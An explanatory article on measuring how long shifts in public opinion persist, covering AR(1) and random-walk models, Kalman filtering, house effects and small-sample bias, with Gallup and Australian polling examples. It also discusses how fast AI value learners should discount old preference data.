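# Estimating how long opinion shocks last, and what the estimates imply for how fast a value learner should forget

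## Opinion shocks, persistence and learners that forget

Opinion persistence is how much of a change in public opinion remains over time. Some changes last for decades and others disappear within weeks. Political scientists estimate persistence with time-series models, which try to separate changes in opinion from survey error. The estimates may also help in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on what people want. Some AI systems learn people's values from their past choices and answers, and the builders have to decide how much weight to give old choices and answers. A sensible weight depends partly on how long changes in opinion usually last.

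American opinion on abortion provides an example. In May 2021, 49% of adults told the polling firm Gallup that they considered themselves "pro-choice". In May 2022 the figure was 55%, after nine years of May readings between 45% and 50%. Gallup's *'Pro-Choice' Identification Rises to Near Record High in U.S.* connects the rise with the Supreme Court. On the evening of May 2, shortly after interviewing began, Politico published a leaked draft of the court's opinion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The court later overturned the constitutional right to abortion in that case.

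A jump like this raises two questions. Did opinion move, or did the 2022 sample happen to contain a higher share of pro-choice people than the population does? And if opinion moved, would the change last? Wlezien (2004), in *The Timeline of Presidential Election Campaigns*, studied both questions using polls from the 15 American presidential elections between 1944 and 2000, asking how much of the variation in the polls was survey error and whether the effects of campaign events lasted until Election Day.

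### Latent opinion and sampling error

Latent opinion is the true share of a population holding a view at a given time. Nobody observes it directly. A poll gives an estimate of it, and the estimate is off by some amount because chance determines who ends up in the sample. This is sampling error. For a simple random sample of n people, its typical size, the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the latent share. With p near 50% and 1,000 respondents the standard error is 1.58 percentage points. About 95% of such polls land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, which is 3.1 points either way, and this is the "margin of error" that newspapers print. Precision grows only with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many interviews.

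The difference between two polls includes the error of both. For two samples of 1,000, the standard error of the difference is 2.24 points, and a six-point jump is 2.7 times as large. Gallup's polls are somewhat less precise than the formula implies, because Gallup weights its respondents to match the national population, which adds variance. Gallup (2026) reports a margin of error of ±4 points for a sample of 1,001, which makes the standard error of the difference about 2.9 points. The jump is then only just statistically significant at the usual level. Polls of this size often fail to detect smaller changes. Jackman (2005), in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, calculated that two polls of 1,200 people have an even chance of detecting a true change of four points, and that a 95% chance requires around 4,000 people in each.

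Gallup's five May readings from 2017 to 2021 average 48%, and the five from 2022 to 2026 (55, 52, 54, 51 and 53) average 53%. Averaging five polls reduces the standard error to about 0.9 points, so the five-point gap between the averages is nearly four times its own standard error. Sampling error is a poor explanation for a gap that large. Gallup also asked the same question every May, so any constant bias in its methods cancels out.

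Latent opinion on this question is the share of adults who would call themselves pro-choice, and that share can rise without anyone thinking differently about abortion. As Gallup noted in 2022, "pro-choice" and "pro-life" have no official definition, and the leak may have tied "pro-life" more closely to opposing *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that the draft proposed to overturn. Some people with mixed feelings about abortion who wanted to keep *Roe* could then have changed labels. This probably doesn't explain the whole rise, though, since the share wanting abortion legal in all or most circumstances also rose, from 45% to 53%, over the same year.

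### Three paths after the same shock

A shock is an unpredicted change in latent opinion in one period, whatever caused it. A court ruling that changes nobody's opinion therefore produces no shock, and a shock can occur without an identifiable event. Persistence is how much of a shock remains in latent opinion after a given time.

Suppose a shock raises latent opinion from 49% to 55%. How long the increase lasts depends on the process that governs opinion. Three simple processes cover the range from no persistence to complete persistence.

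White noise is a sequence of unrelated random values with an average of zero and a constant variance. If the departures of opinion from 49% are white noise, this period's departure doesn't help predict the next one, and the expected level one period later is 49%.

In a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), a fixed fraction of each departure carries over into the next period:

x(t) = φ·x(t − 1) + ε(t).

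Here x(t) is the distance of latent opinion from its resting level in period t, ε(t) is the new white-noise shock, and φ is a coefficient that normally lies between 0 and 1 for opinion data. After k periods, a fraction φ^k of the original shock remains.

When φ equals 1, the equation becomes a random walk, in which each period's opinion is the previous period's opinion plus a new shock. *Autocorrelations and Autoregressive Models*, a textbook chapter, treats this case separately from the autoregression because the series is no longer stationary. It has no level to return to, so all six points stay in the expected path permanently.

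| Process | At the shock | After 1 period | After 5 | After 14 | After 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AR(1), φ = 0.95 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Random walk | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The numbers are the percentage points of the original shock that remain. A real series never follows such a clean path, because new shocks arrive in every period and surveys add error. State-space models account for both, most often through the Kalman filter, an algorithm that revises an estimate of latent opinion with each new poll. White-noise movement in opinion is especially hard to separate from sampling error, because both are gone by the next poll. Sample sizes help to tell them apart, since sampling error cannot be the only cause if the polls vary by more than their sample sizes can explain.

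Choosing between these processes also implies a claim about how people form opinions. *Understanding persuasion and activation in presidential campaigns* (Kaplan, Park and Gelman, 2011) describes two rival accounts of elections in these terms. On the random-walk account, news and strategy shift a candidate's support, which is equally likely to rise or fall at any moment. On the mean-reversion account, the economy and party loyalty determine where voters will end up, and the campaign gives them the chance to get there. A six-point gain in September therefore helps a candidate much more if support follows a random walk than if it reverts to a mean.

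For an AR(1), a single number summarises persistence. The shock half-life h is the time after which half of a shock has faded, and it solves φ^h = 0.5. The solution, which also appears in the online teaching chapter *Autoregressive (AR) Models*, is

h = ln(0.5)/ln(φ).

With φ = 0.95 the half-life is 13.5 periods, which is about two weeks in a daily series and more than a year in a monthly one. When φ is close to 1, a small error in estimating it causes a large error in the half-life. The half-life is 3.1 periods at φ = 0.80 but 69 periods at φ = 0.99.

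Polling on gun laws shows how much a half-life estimate can depend on the assumed resting level. Gallup's *Diminished Majority Supports Stricter Gun Laws In U.S.* reports that 52% of Americans wanted stricter laws on gun sales in October 2021, 66% in June 2022, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, and 57% in October 2022. If opinion was returning to 52%, it lost nine of the fourteen points in four months, a half-life of about 2.7 months. But Stanford's *Overall Policy Direction*, a summary of surveys from 2022 to 2025, shows support settling in the mid-to-high 50s and reaching 60% in October 2025. If the resting level had itself risen to 57%, the temporary part of the shock was already over by October 2022, and its half-life was shorter still. The rest of the shock would then have been permanent, which neither a pure AR(1) nor a pure random walk allows.

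The abortion shock has lasted much longer. Hogenboom-Jones (2026), in *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion*, a report for Gallup, calls the shift "the new normal" after four years. That describes the readings fairly, but they do not establish that the change is permanent. A permanent rise from 48% to 53% fits the five readings since 2022 with a typical error of 1.4 points. A six-point shock from the same base, fading with a half-life of ten years, fits them with a typical error of 1.3 points. Both errors are smaller than the standard error of a single poll. Five yearly polls are too few to distinguish a permanent shift from a slow fade, and even by 2032 the two would differ by only about two points.

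### Forgetting factors and windows

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value from their choices, ratings or statements. Many large language models are trained partly this way. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones.

The usual methods ignore when each of those judgments was made. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that standard preference training weights outdated judgments the same as fresh ones, so a change in what people prefer looks like labelling error. If preferences drift, the learner has to discount its old data, and there are two common ways to do this.

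One way for a learner to forget is to use a forgetting factor, λ, a number below 1 that multiplies the weight of each past observation in every period, so that an observation k periods old has weight λ^k. The forgetting half-life is the age at which the weight has fallen by half, which is 13.5 periods for λ = 0.95. Son and colleagues build a factor of this kind into the training of language models. Another way is to use a window, in which the learner keeps only the N most recent observations, where N is a fixed number called the window length.

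Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use exponential discounting in a simulated population where everyone has a personal AI assistant. At each step, the assistant's model of its user's values closes a fixed fraction, 1 − λ, of the gap to the user's current values. When that fraction is small, the model goes stale. The assistant also influences its user, so a stale model pulls the user's values back towards the old ones. They call this danger value lock-in.

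Discounting old data too fast also causes errors. A learner that kept only the latest survey on gun laws would have put support for stricter laws at 66% in June 2022, which was nine points too high by October. It would have adopted a fad, meaning a view that was widespread for a few months. A learner that discounted nothing would do badly on abortion. Giving equal weight to every May poll from 2013 to 2026 puts the pro-choice share at just under 50%, against an average of 53% since the leak, because most of those polls were taken before *Dobbs*. *Incremental Roseland* (2026), a paper on analysing streams of data, describes the same trade-off in general terms. A longer window reduces sampling error, which is proportional to one over the square root of the effective number of observations. If the source drifts, a longer window also increases lag error, which comes from describing the data as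 they were over the window instead of as they are now.

Surveys have recorded dated answers to the same questions for decades, far longer than any value learner has been running. Can researchers use the persistence they estimate from those surveys to set how fast a value learner forgets?

Using the autoregressive coefficient φ estimated from surveys as the learner's forgetting factor λ fails because, at both extremes of persistence, it gives the reverse of what the learner needs. This is so even though a coefficient of 0.95 and a forgetting factor of 0.95 both have a half-life of 13.5 periods. When shocks are permanent, φ is 1, and a learner with a forgetting factor of 1 never discounts old data, even though they describe a level that opinion has left for good. When shocks vanish within one period, φ is 0, and the learner discards everything except the latest answers, even though the average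 of all past answers would predict the next period better. A workable rule also has to account for the size of the shocks and the noise in the answers.

Noise in a value learner's data may also differ from noise in a poll. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the choices over three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to the same choice 6–20% of the time. Some participants seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others' answers seemed to vary randomly. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention. How long a change lasts is some evidence of which kind it is, but it isn't conclusive, because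 people can soon abandon a considered judgment or hold a prejudice for life.

A single forgetting speed may not suit everything a learner tracks. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) tested a system that chooses among language models' responses for individual users, and changed some of the users' preferences partway through. Their method reopens only the parts of the learned preferences where its predictions have started to go wrong. It scored 3 to 10 points higher than windows and discounting applied uniformly, which also discard preferences that still hold. The same problem arises with public opinion. The abortion and gun-law shocks came within weeks of each other in the same country in the spring of 2022, yet a forgetting factor suited to one would have been wrong for the other.

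## How a Kalman filter turns polls into an estimate of opinion

A Kalman filter moves its estimate of latent opinion part of the way towards each new poll. How far it moves the estimate depends on how precise the estimate and the poll are, and on how much opinion usually changes between polls. The filter therefore needs a model of how opinion changes and how polls measure it.

### The local level model

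The local level model is the simplest such model. It has one equation for the polls and one for opinion:

y(t) = m(t) + e(t)

m(t) = m(t − 1) + w(t).

Here m(t) is latent opinion in period t, and y(t) is a poll from that period. The survey error e(t) has mean zero and variance V. The shock w(t) has mean zero and variance W, the step variance, which determines how far opinion tends to move in one period. The second equation makes latent opinion a random walk.

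For a poll of 1,000 people near 50%, V is about 2.5, the square of the 1.58-point standard error. Suppose the daily steps in opinion have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so that W is 0.04. The signal-to-noise ratio q, which is W divided by V, is then 0.016. Opinion typically moves far less in a day than the error in a single poll, but the steps of a random walk accumulate. After 100 days their combined standard deviation is 2 points, which is larger than the poll's standard error. It therefore takes a few months of polls, rather than two consecutive daily ones, to learn much about how opinion has changed.

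### One update, worked through

Suppose yesterday's estimate of latent opinion was 50%, with a variance of 1, and a poll of 1,000 people today shows 53%. The filter goes through these steps:

| Step | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predict today's level | a = yesterday's estimate | 50 |
| Find the prediction's variance | A = yesterday's variance + W | 1 + 0.04 = 1.04 |
| Compare the poll with the prediction | v = y − a | 53 − 50 = 3 |
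| Compute the gain | K = A/(A + V) | 1.04/(1.04 + 2.49) = 0.29 |
| Update the estimate | a + K·v | 50 + 0.29 × 3 = 50.9 |
| Update the variance | (1 − K)·A | 0.7055 × 1.04 = 0.73 |

The prediction equals yesterday's estimate because a random walk is as likely to go up as down. Its variance is slightly higher than yesterday's, since opinion may have moved overnight. The filter then moves the estimate toward the poll by a fraction of the gap between poll and prediction. This fraction is the Kalman gain, K. It is larger when the prediction is less certain or the poll is more precise. Here the poll is three points above the prediction, and the estimate rises by 0.9 points. The standard error of the estimate falls from 1 point to 0.86.

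The gain is easier to interpret as a share of respondents. A variance of 1.04 is about what a poll of 2,400 people would have, so the filter in effect combines a poll of 2,400 that showed 50% with a poll of 1,000 that showed 53%. The gain is the second poll's share of the 3,400 respondents, or 29%. Jackman uses the same rule to pool two polls from the same dates, weighting each by its precision, which is the inverse of its variance. In Jackman's example, pooling a poll of 1,400 people that shows 53% with one of 2,500 that shows 50% gives an estimate of 51.1%. Its margin of error is 1.5 points, compared with 2.6 and 2.0 for the separate polls.

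The gain changes with the size and timing of the polls. If today's poll had 4,000 respondents, the gain would be 0.63 and the new estimate 51.9%. Without a poll, the filter only makes its prediction, so the estimate stays the same and its variance grows by 0.04 each day. Over 30 days without polls, the variance would rise from 0.73 to 1.93, and the gain for the next poll of 1,000 respondents would be 0.44. When polls of equal size arrive at regular intervals, the gain settles at a constant value.

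### Filtering and smoothing

The estimate of 50.9% uses today's poll and earlier ones. Statisticians call this filtering. Smoothing uses the whole series, including polls taken after the date being estimated.

Suppose tomorrow's poll, again of 1,000 people, shows 50%. The filter's estimate for tomorrow is 50.7%, and its estimate for today remains 50.9%. A smoother also works backwards through the series. It lowers today's estimate to 50.7%, because the second poll makes it more likely that the 53% was partly sampling error. It also lowers today's standard error from 0.86 to 0.75 points. The filtered and smoothed estimates are identical at the last date in a series because there are no later polls.

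A value learner that acts in real time can smooth its estimate of what people wanted last year, which may help its builders check old decisions or estimate W, but it has no later polls with which to smooth its estimate of what they want now. A smoothed chart of past opinion therefore overstates how well a learner would have followed that opinion at the time. Turning points look clear on such a chart because the smoother used polls taken after them.

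Green, Gerber and De Boef (1999), in *Tracking opinion over time*, recommended that survey researchers use Kalman filtering and smoothing to separate sampling error from real change, accumulate information across surveys, fill in missing dates and forecast. In their examples, which used party identification (the party people consider themselves to belong to), the method greatly reduced sampling error. Forecasting is the only one of the four uses that can't draw on polls taken after the date being estimated.

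### House effects

The local level model treats every poll as correct on average. In practice polling firms differ in how they reach people, word their questions and weight the answers, and these differences tend to push a firm's results in the same direction each time. A house effect is the constant lean of one polling firm relative to the others. Adding it changes the equation for the polls to

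y(t) = m(t) + d(j) + e(t),

where d(j) is the house effect of firm j.

This creates an identification problem. If we add one point to latent opinion on every date and subtract one point from every house effect, the model fits the polls exactly as well as before. The analyst can estimate from the polls how much firms differ from each other but not which of them is right, and so has to supply one more piece of information.

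Five organisations published 66 polls, with over 72,000 interviews, between mid-June 2004 and Australia's federal election on 9 October. Their figures for the governing Coalition ranged from 42% to 54% of the two-party-preferred vote, which is the split between the two main sides after counting minor-party voters' lower preferences. That range was wider than the range of actual results in 22 elections since 1949. Differences between the organisations accounted for 41% of the variation among the polls. Jackman fixed latent opinion on election day at the Coalition's actual share, 52.74%, and estimated the daily path of opinion and the five house effects together.

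The estimated path moved much less than the polls did. Coalition support rose from 50.6% on 29 August, when the government announced the election, to 52.8% on 16 September, and then barely changed. The 95% interval for the August figure runs from 48.2% to 52.6%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The probability that support rose at all is 0.977. In first preferences, which count only each voter's top choice, the Coalition gained over four points from its low in August.

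The biases were larger than the movement in the two-party vote. An online poll by the Australian National University and the website ninemsn underestimated the Coalition by 5.7 points on average. Roy Morgan's polls, nearly all face to face, underestimated it by 4.9 points and Newspoll by just under 3. The other two firms, ACNielsen and Galaxy, had no statistically significant bias. Someone who compared a Morgan poll one week with a Galaxy poll the next would have seen a swing of about five points even if opinion had not changed.

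An election result reveals preferences that are normally hidden, but an analyst who uses it to measure polling bias must also allow for opinion to change before the vote. In *Bias and excess variance in election polling*, Tierney and Volfovsky (2024) modelled preferences as a random walk that ends at the result, using American presidential polls from 2004 to 2020 and Senate polls from 1992 to 2020. Earlier methods assumed that preferences were constant or followed a straight line in the last weeks, so they counted some late changes of mind as polling error. Tierney and Volfovsky conclude that those methods overstated the bias by about 10% in presidential elections and 25% in Senate elections.

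During a campaign there is no result to check the polls against, and most survey questions about values never get one. The analyst therefore has to make an assumption about the polling firms as a group. *Bayesian Aggregation*, which describes the Australian blog Mark the Ballot's model for the election due in 2028, sets the median house effect to zero. This assumes that half the firms lean towards each side and that the middle of the industry is correct. The blog's author calls the assumption "somewhat ad hoc" and warns that the whole industry can be wrong in either direction.

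*Turnaround*, Jackman's chapter on the 2025 Australian election, reports a final polling average of 52.2% for Labor, about three points below the result of 55.3%. More polls of the same kind would not have removed the error, because the firms shared it. Newer models have the same weakness. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (Han, Gelman and Vehtari, 2026) examines a forecasting model developed with *The Economist*. The model has separate terms for the polling firm, the interview method, the type of voter sampled and the errors that polls in a state have in common. Those common errors have an expected value of zero, and Han and colleagues point out that their size cannot be estimated from the polls of a single election.

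A shared bias distorts estimates of persistence if it varies over time, but has little effect if it is constant, because it then raises or lowers the whole path without changing its shape. Jackman's average had Labor at 48% on New Year's Day 2025. If the polls already underestimated Labor by three points then, Labor gained a little over four points in four months. If the early polls were accurate, it gained 7.3. The size of the shift depends on when the bias began, which the polls don't directly show.

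A change in the mix of polling firms can also look like a change in opinion. In June 2026 the Democrats' lead in an average of polls on voting for the US House of Representatives fell from 6.7 to 5.5 points in two weeks. Strength In Numbers' *Beware phantom poll swings (and how to spot them)* attributes much of the fall to a run of polls from firms that lean to the right. The average already corrected for such differences between firms, but only partly.

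### Estimating the step variance

To run the filter, the analyst needs values for V and W. Sample sizes give an approximate value for V. McAvoy (1998), in *Measurement Models for Time Series Analysis*, used this method on quarterly polls from 1981 to 1988 about American opposition to building more nuclear power plants. McAvoy noted that the formula for a simple random sample probably understates the error. Mark the Ballot instead estimates the noise from the spread of the polls, and the estimate corresponds to samples of about 1,000 to 1,500 people, fewer than the firms report interviewing.

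W is harder to find, because nobody observes the steps. One method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the value that makes the observed polls most probable. The analyst picks a trial value of W, runs the filter through the whole series and records each gap v(t) between poll and prediction. The model also gives the variance that each gap should have, F(t) = A + V. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the log-likelihood, apart from a constant, is

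−½ Σ [ln F(t) + v(t)²/F(t)].

If W is too small, the gaps are larger than F(t) implies and the second term becomes large. If W is too large, the gaps are smaller than it implies and the first term is needlessly large. The best W balances the two terms. McAvoy estimated the nuclear power model this way.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of W, and updates it with the polls. Jackman's prior made every daily standard deviation between 0 and 1 point equally likely. Updating it with the polls gives a range of plausible step sizes, which the intervals around the opinion estimates take into account.

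Current poll averages use quite different step sizes. The model in 50+1's *Making polling averages react to campaign events* (2026) estimates the typical daily step from the polls in each race, and usually finds about 0.3 points. Its steps follow a Laplace distribution, which produces more very small and very large steps than a normal distribution does. 50+1 has since added special handling for major campaign events. Mark the Ballot sets the step size by hand. The daily standard deviation was 0.1 points until June 2026, when Mark the Ballot (2026) raised it to 0.15 because voters seemed to have reacted quickly to the government's May budget. That more than doubled the step variance, from 0.01 to 0.0225, and Mark the Ballot acknowledged that the model now filters out less noise.

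Even the larger value is hard to reconcile with the rise of One Nation, a right-wing populist party, from about 9% in the blog's estimates in mid-2025 to 28.5% in June 2026. With daily steps of 0.15 points, the standard deviation of a year's change is 2.9 points, so a rise of nearly 20 points should almost never happen. The estimate still followed the polls upwards, as a Kalman filter will if enough polls agree. But support kept moving in the same direction for months, so the steps were evidently not independent, and the local level model has no term for such a trend.

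### Why the estimate is often zero

Maximum likelihood often gives a step variance of exactly zero when the true value is small but positive, which statisticians call the pile-up problem. In a short series, the polls will often happen to vary no more than they would from sampling error alone. The best-fitting variance would then be zero or less, and since a variance can't be negative, the estimate is zero.

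Stock and Watson (1998), in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, calculated how often this happens in the local level model. The probability depends on the number of observations multiplied by the ratio of the steps' standard deviation to the noise's. In the worked example the ratio is 0.2/1.58, or about 0.13, so 40 daily polls give a product of about 5. At that value, maximum likelihood gives zero 65% of the time if it treats the starting level of opinion as a fixed unknown, and 35% of the time if it averages over possible starting levels. With 120 daily polls, these figures fall to about 14% and 5%.

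Surveys of social attitudes are usually yearly, which makes the problem worse. Gallup's May polls on abortion from 2013 to 2026, for example, give only 14 readings. If each reading had a standard error of 2 points and opinion really moved with a standard deviation of 1 point a year, the product would be 14 × 1/2 = 7. The two versions of maximum likelihood would then estimate zero movement in about 48% and 24% of cases. These figures are rough because Stock and Watson's calculations are approximations for long series.

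Stock and Watson's own application shows that an estimate of zero can be misleading. They modelled growth in American output per person from 1947 to 1995 as a slowly moving trend plus noise. One version of maximum likelihood put the step variance at zero, which implies a constant trend of 1.8% a year. They also used estimators that are as likely to be too high as too low. The largest of those estimates implied that trend growth had slowed by about 0.9 percentage points between the 1950s and the 1990s. The 90% confidence interval for that estimate also included zero, so the data were compatible with both no slowdown and a substantial one.

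If a learner's builders set W to an estimate of zero, the learner would never forget. Its gain would shrink towards zero as polls accumulate, and its estimate of opinion would become the average of all polls so far, weighted by sample size. A Bayesian estimate that averages over the plausible step sizes avoids an exact zero. But when a series is short, the prior largely determines the answer, so the builders are relying on their own guess about how fast opinion moves.

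### Permanent shocks by assumption

In a local level model, every shock is permanent. After the poll in the worked example, the forecast is 50.9% for tomorrow, next month and next year, though the uncertainty grows over time. The data can change the estimate of W, and therefore the estimated size of the shocks, but no value of W makes a shock fade.

The filter's smooth line is therefore no evidence that changes in opinion last. Suppose latent opinion rises by six points for a single day and then returns to its old level. With one poll a day and a constant gain of 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.6 points on average, and because of the gain it takes about seven more polls to lose half of that. On a chart, this large one-day change looks like a small one that lasted a week or two. If the six-point rise had been permanent, the estimate would have taken about seven polls to rise by half that amount,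 and a sudden jump would have looked like a gradual rise.

In Jackman's estimates for 2004, the Coalition's gain lasted from mid-September until the vote. The evidence for this is the later polls and the result, not the smoothness of the line, because the model would have produced a smooth line even if the gain had been fading.

McAvoy let shocks fade by replacing the random walk with a first-order autoregression in a model of opinion on nuclear power. McAvoy also used simulations to show why such a model should include survey error. The true autoregressive coefficient was 0.88, which gives a shock half-life of 5.4 periods. When measurement error had three times the variance of the shocks, ordinary regression gave an average coefficient of 0.545, a half-life of 1.1 periods, while maximum likelihood with the Kalman filter gave 0.876.

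For the actual polls on nuclear power, the estimated coefficient was 0.718, a half-life of about two quarters. Its standard error was 0.127, so values from roughly 0.47 to 0.97 are plausible, which correspond to half-lives from less than one quarter to about five years. McAvoy also tested whether the series could be a random walk with a steady drift, and could not reject that possibility. A filter built on either assumption could fit the 31 quarters of data reasonably well, but the forecasts would be very different. If opposition were ten points above its average, the autoregression would predict that 2.7 of those points remained a year later, and the local level model would predict all ten.

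## Measuring how long a shock lasts

McAvoy's two forecasts for nuclear power differ because they use different values of the autoregressive coefficient φ. The simplest way to estimate φ is to regress each poll on the one before it. If y(t) is a poll's distance from the average of the series, the least-squares estimate is

Σ y(t)·y(t − 1) / Σ y(t − 1)².

The estimate of φ is almost the same as the first autocorrelation, the correlation between polls one period apart. The formula ln(0.5)/ln(φ) converts this estimate into a half-life.

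This procedure usually underestimates how long shocks last, because survey error and a short series both lower the estimate of φ. Correcting for both can still leave the half-life very uncertain when φ is close to 1.

### Survey error

Suppose latent opinion follows an AR(1) with φ = 0.95 and varies around its resting level with a standard deviation of 2 points, or a variance of 4. Polls of 1,000 people add survey error with a variance of 2.5, so the polls have a variance of 6.5. Because the errors in successive polls are unrelated, they add nothing to the covariance between one poll and the next, which is 0.95 × 4 = 3.8. The first autocorrelation of the polls is therefore 3.8/6.5 = 0.58, which gives a half-life of 1.3 periods instead of the true 13.5. With monthly polls, an analyst would conclude that half of a shock fades within six weeks, when it takes more than a year.

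Collecting more polls of the same size doesn't help, because the estimate converges to 0.58. Larger polls help somewhat, but even with 4,000 respondents in each, the autocorrelation would be 0.82 and the half-life 3.5 periods, which is still far too short.

One correction uses the second autocorrelation, the correlation between polls two periods apart. In this model, the correlation between polls k periods apart is R·φ^k, where R is the share of the polls' variance that comes from latent opinion (0.62 in the example). The first autocorrelation is 0.585 and the second is 0.555. Dividing the second by the first cancels R and leaves 0.95, the true φ. But the ratio is unreliable in a short series. If chance lowered the second autocorrelation to 0.50, the ratio would be 0.855 and the half-life 4.4 periods, while a chance rise to 0.60 would put the ratio above 1, where no half-life exists.

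An analyst who knows the sample sizes can instead subtract the error variance directly, which gives φ = 3.8/(6.5 − 2.5) = 0.95. This estimate depends heavily on the error variance used. A variance of 2.0 would give φ = 0.84 and a half-life of 4.1 periods, while 2.7 would give φ = 1, a random walk. Real polls often have more error than their sample sizes imply, so subtracting only the variance calculated from sample size leaves some of the bias.

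A state-space model like McAvoy's, which combines an AR(1) for latent opinion with a separate term for survey error, uses all the autocorrelations together and can allow for missing periods and polls of different sizes. Measurement error also affects psychologists' repeated records of one person's mood. Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker (2015), in *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling*, compared a model of this kind with a more general one that absorbs the error into a moving-average term. The model with an explicit error term recovered the true parameters better overall. They recommend fitting it with Bayesian methods for the short series typical in psychology.

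### Short series

Even without survey error, least squares underestimates φ in a short series. The average error is about −(1 + 3φ)/T, where T is the number of periods. For a true φ of 0.95 it has these effects:

| Periods (T) | Average estimate of φ | Half-life at that estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.82 | 3.5 |
| 60 | 0.89 | 5.7 |
| 120 | 0.92 | 8.1 |
| 240 | 0.93 | 10.1 |
| No limit | 0.95 | 13.5 |

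About half of this bias arises because the analyst doesn't know the resting level and estimates it with the average of the series. Opinion that moves slowly can spend most of a short series above its resting level, which makes the average too high. Because the average runs through the middle of the observed path, opinion seems to keep returning to it, and shocks seem to fade faster than they do.

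McAvoy's estimate of 0.718 came from 31 quarters of data. The formula would raise it to about 0.83, and the half-life from about two quarters to nearly four. This is only a rough guide, since the formula assumes that opinion is measured without error.

Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, point out that the formula is also inaccurate for very short series. They simulated 10,000 series for each of 191 values of φ and used the results to map each estimate to a corrected one. With 15 observations, about as many as Gallup's yearly abortion polls since 2013, their method corrects any estimate above 0.5 to a value close to 1, so 15 readings can't distinguish a moderately persistent series from an extremely persistent one. The correction removed nearly all of the average bias but made individual estimates more variable. The typical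 total error rose slightly at 15 observations, from 0.263 to 0.286, and hardly changed at 30.

Median-unbiased estimation is the standard remedy in economics. Andrews (1991), in *Exactly Unbiased Estimation of First Order Autoregressive-Unit Root Models*, proposed an estimator that is equally likely to be too high or too low. The analyst picks a trial value of φ, uses it to simulate many series as long as the real one, estimates φ in each by least squares, and takes the median of those estimates. The analyst repeats this for many trial values and chooses the one whose median matches the least-squares estimate from the real data.

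If an estimate of φ is equally likely to be too high or too low, so is the half-life calculated from it, because a higher φ always means a longer half-life. This is an advantage of using the median. An estimator of φ that is correct on average does not generally give half-lives that are correct on average, because the half-life rises increasingly steeply as φ approaches 1.

McCulloch (2008), in *Median-Unbiased Estimation of Higher Order Autoregressive/Unit Root Processes*, estimated the persistence of the errors in an equation for US money demand. Least squares gave φ = 0.904, a half-life of 6.9 periods. In simulations, the median least squares estimate was 0.904 when the true value was 0.950. The median-unbiased estimate was therefore 0.950, a half-life of 13.5 periods, almost twice as long. Andrews and Chen (1994), in *Approximately Median-Unbiased Estimation of Autoregressive Models*,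 had extended median-unbiased estimation to autoregressions with more than one lag. They found that most of the economic series they examined were substantially more persistent than least squares suggested.

Andrews' method assumes that the analyst observes the series directly, so it doesn't remove the effect of survey error. For polls, the analyst could add survey error to the simulated series and fit the same state-space model to the real and simulated data.

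### Half-lives when φ is close to 1

The half-life rises without limit as φ approaches 1:

| φ | Half-life in periods | Shock remaining after 12 periods | After 60 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 28% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 54% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 69.0 | 89% | 55% |
| 1 | Infinite | 100% | 100% |

In a long series, the standard error of φ is about √((1 − φ²)/T). With φ = 0.95 and 60 periods, it is 0.04, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.87 to above 1. The half-life could be as short as five periods, or shocks could be permanent. An analyst would need about 234 periods, or nearly 20 years of monthly polls, to bring the upper limit down to 0.99. The interval for the half-life would then run from about 7 months to 69. Survey error would make it wider.

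The normal approximation behind these figures is poor when φ is near 1. Andrews' simulations also provide exact confidence intervals if the analyst matches the observed estimate to the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the simulated estimates instead of the median. In McCulloch's example, the interval for φ is 0.873 to 1, so the interval for the half-life runs from five periods to infinity. If φ were 1, least squares would still give an estimate of 0.904 or less about 21% of the time.

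Economists have spent decades on this problem with exchange rates, estimating how quickly a currency returns to purchasing power parity, the rate at which it buys the same goods at home and abroad. Lopez, Murray and Papell (2009), in *Median-Unbiased Estimation in DF-GLS Regressions and the PPP Puzzle*, describe an earlier consensus that deviations from parity had a half-life of three to five years. Studies that corrected for bias, using quarterly data since 1973, found that most intervals for the half-life ran from just over one year to infinity.

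Lopez and colleagues obtained narrower intervals with over a century of yearly data and a more efficient method. Their median half-life for nine currencies was 7.5 years, with a median interval of about 3 to 21 years. But they started with 16 currencies and kept only the nine for which a test had rejected a random walk, which helps explain why the upper limits are finite. Few polling series are this long, and polls, unlike exchange rates, have sampling error.

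An analyst can avoid an infinite upper limit by reporting how much of a shock remains after a fixed time. McCulloch's interval for φ implies that between 20% and 100% of a shock remains after 12 periods. This range is no more informative about whether shocks last, but it is easier to use in a forecast.

### Shocks with a known cause

The methods described so far infer persistence from all the unexplained movement in a series. Researchers can also follow the effect of an event whose timing they know.

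In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) measured how long television advertising affected people's preferences in the 2000 American presidential election. They combined about 12,000 interviews, conducted between 1 September and Election Day, with daily counts of each candidate's advertisements in the 75 largest media markets. Advertising varied between places and days, so they could compare the effects of recent and older advertisements. Advertisements shown on the day of the interview had 38 times as much effect per viewing as those from the previous six weeks. The advertisements had no detectable effect on respondents who said they never watched television news, which suggests that the method measured the effect of advertising and not of other campaign activity.

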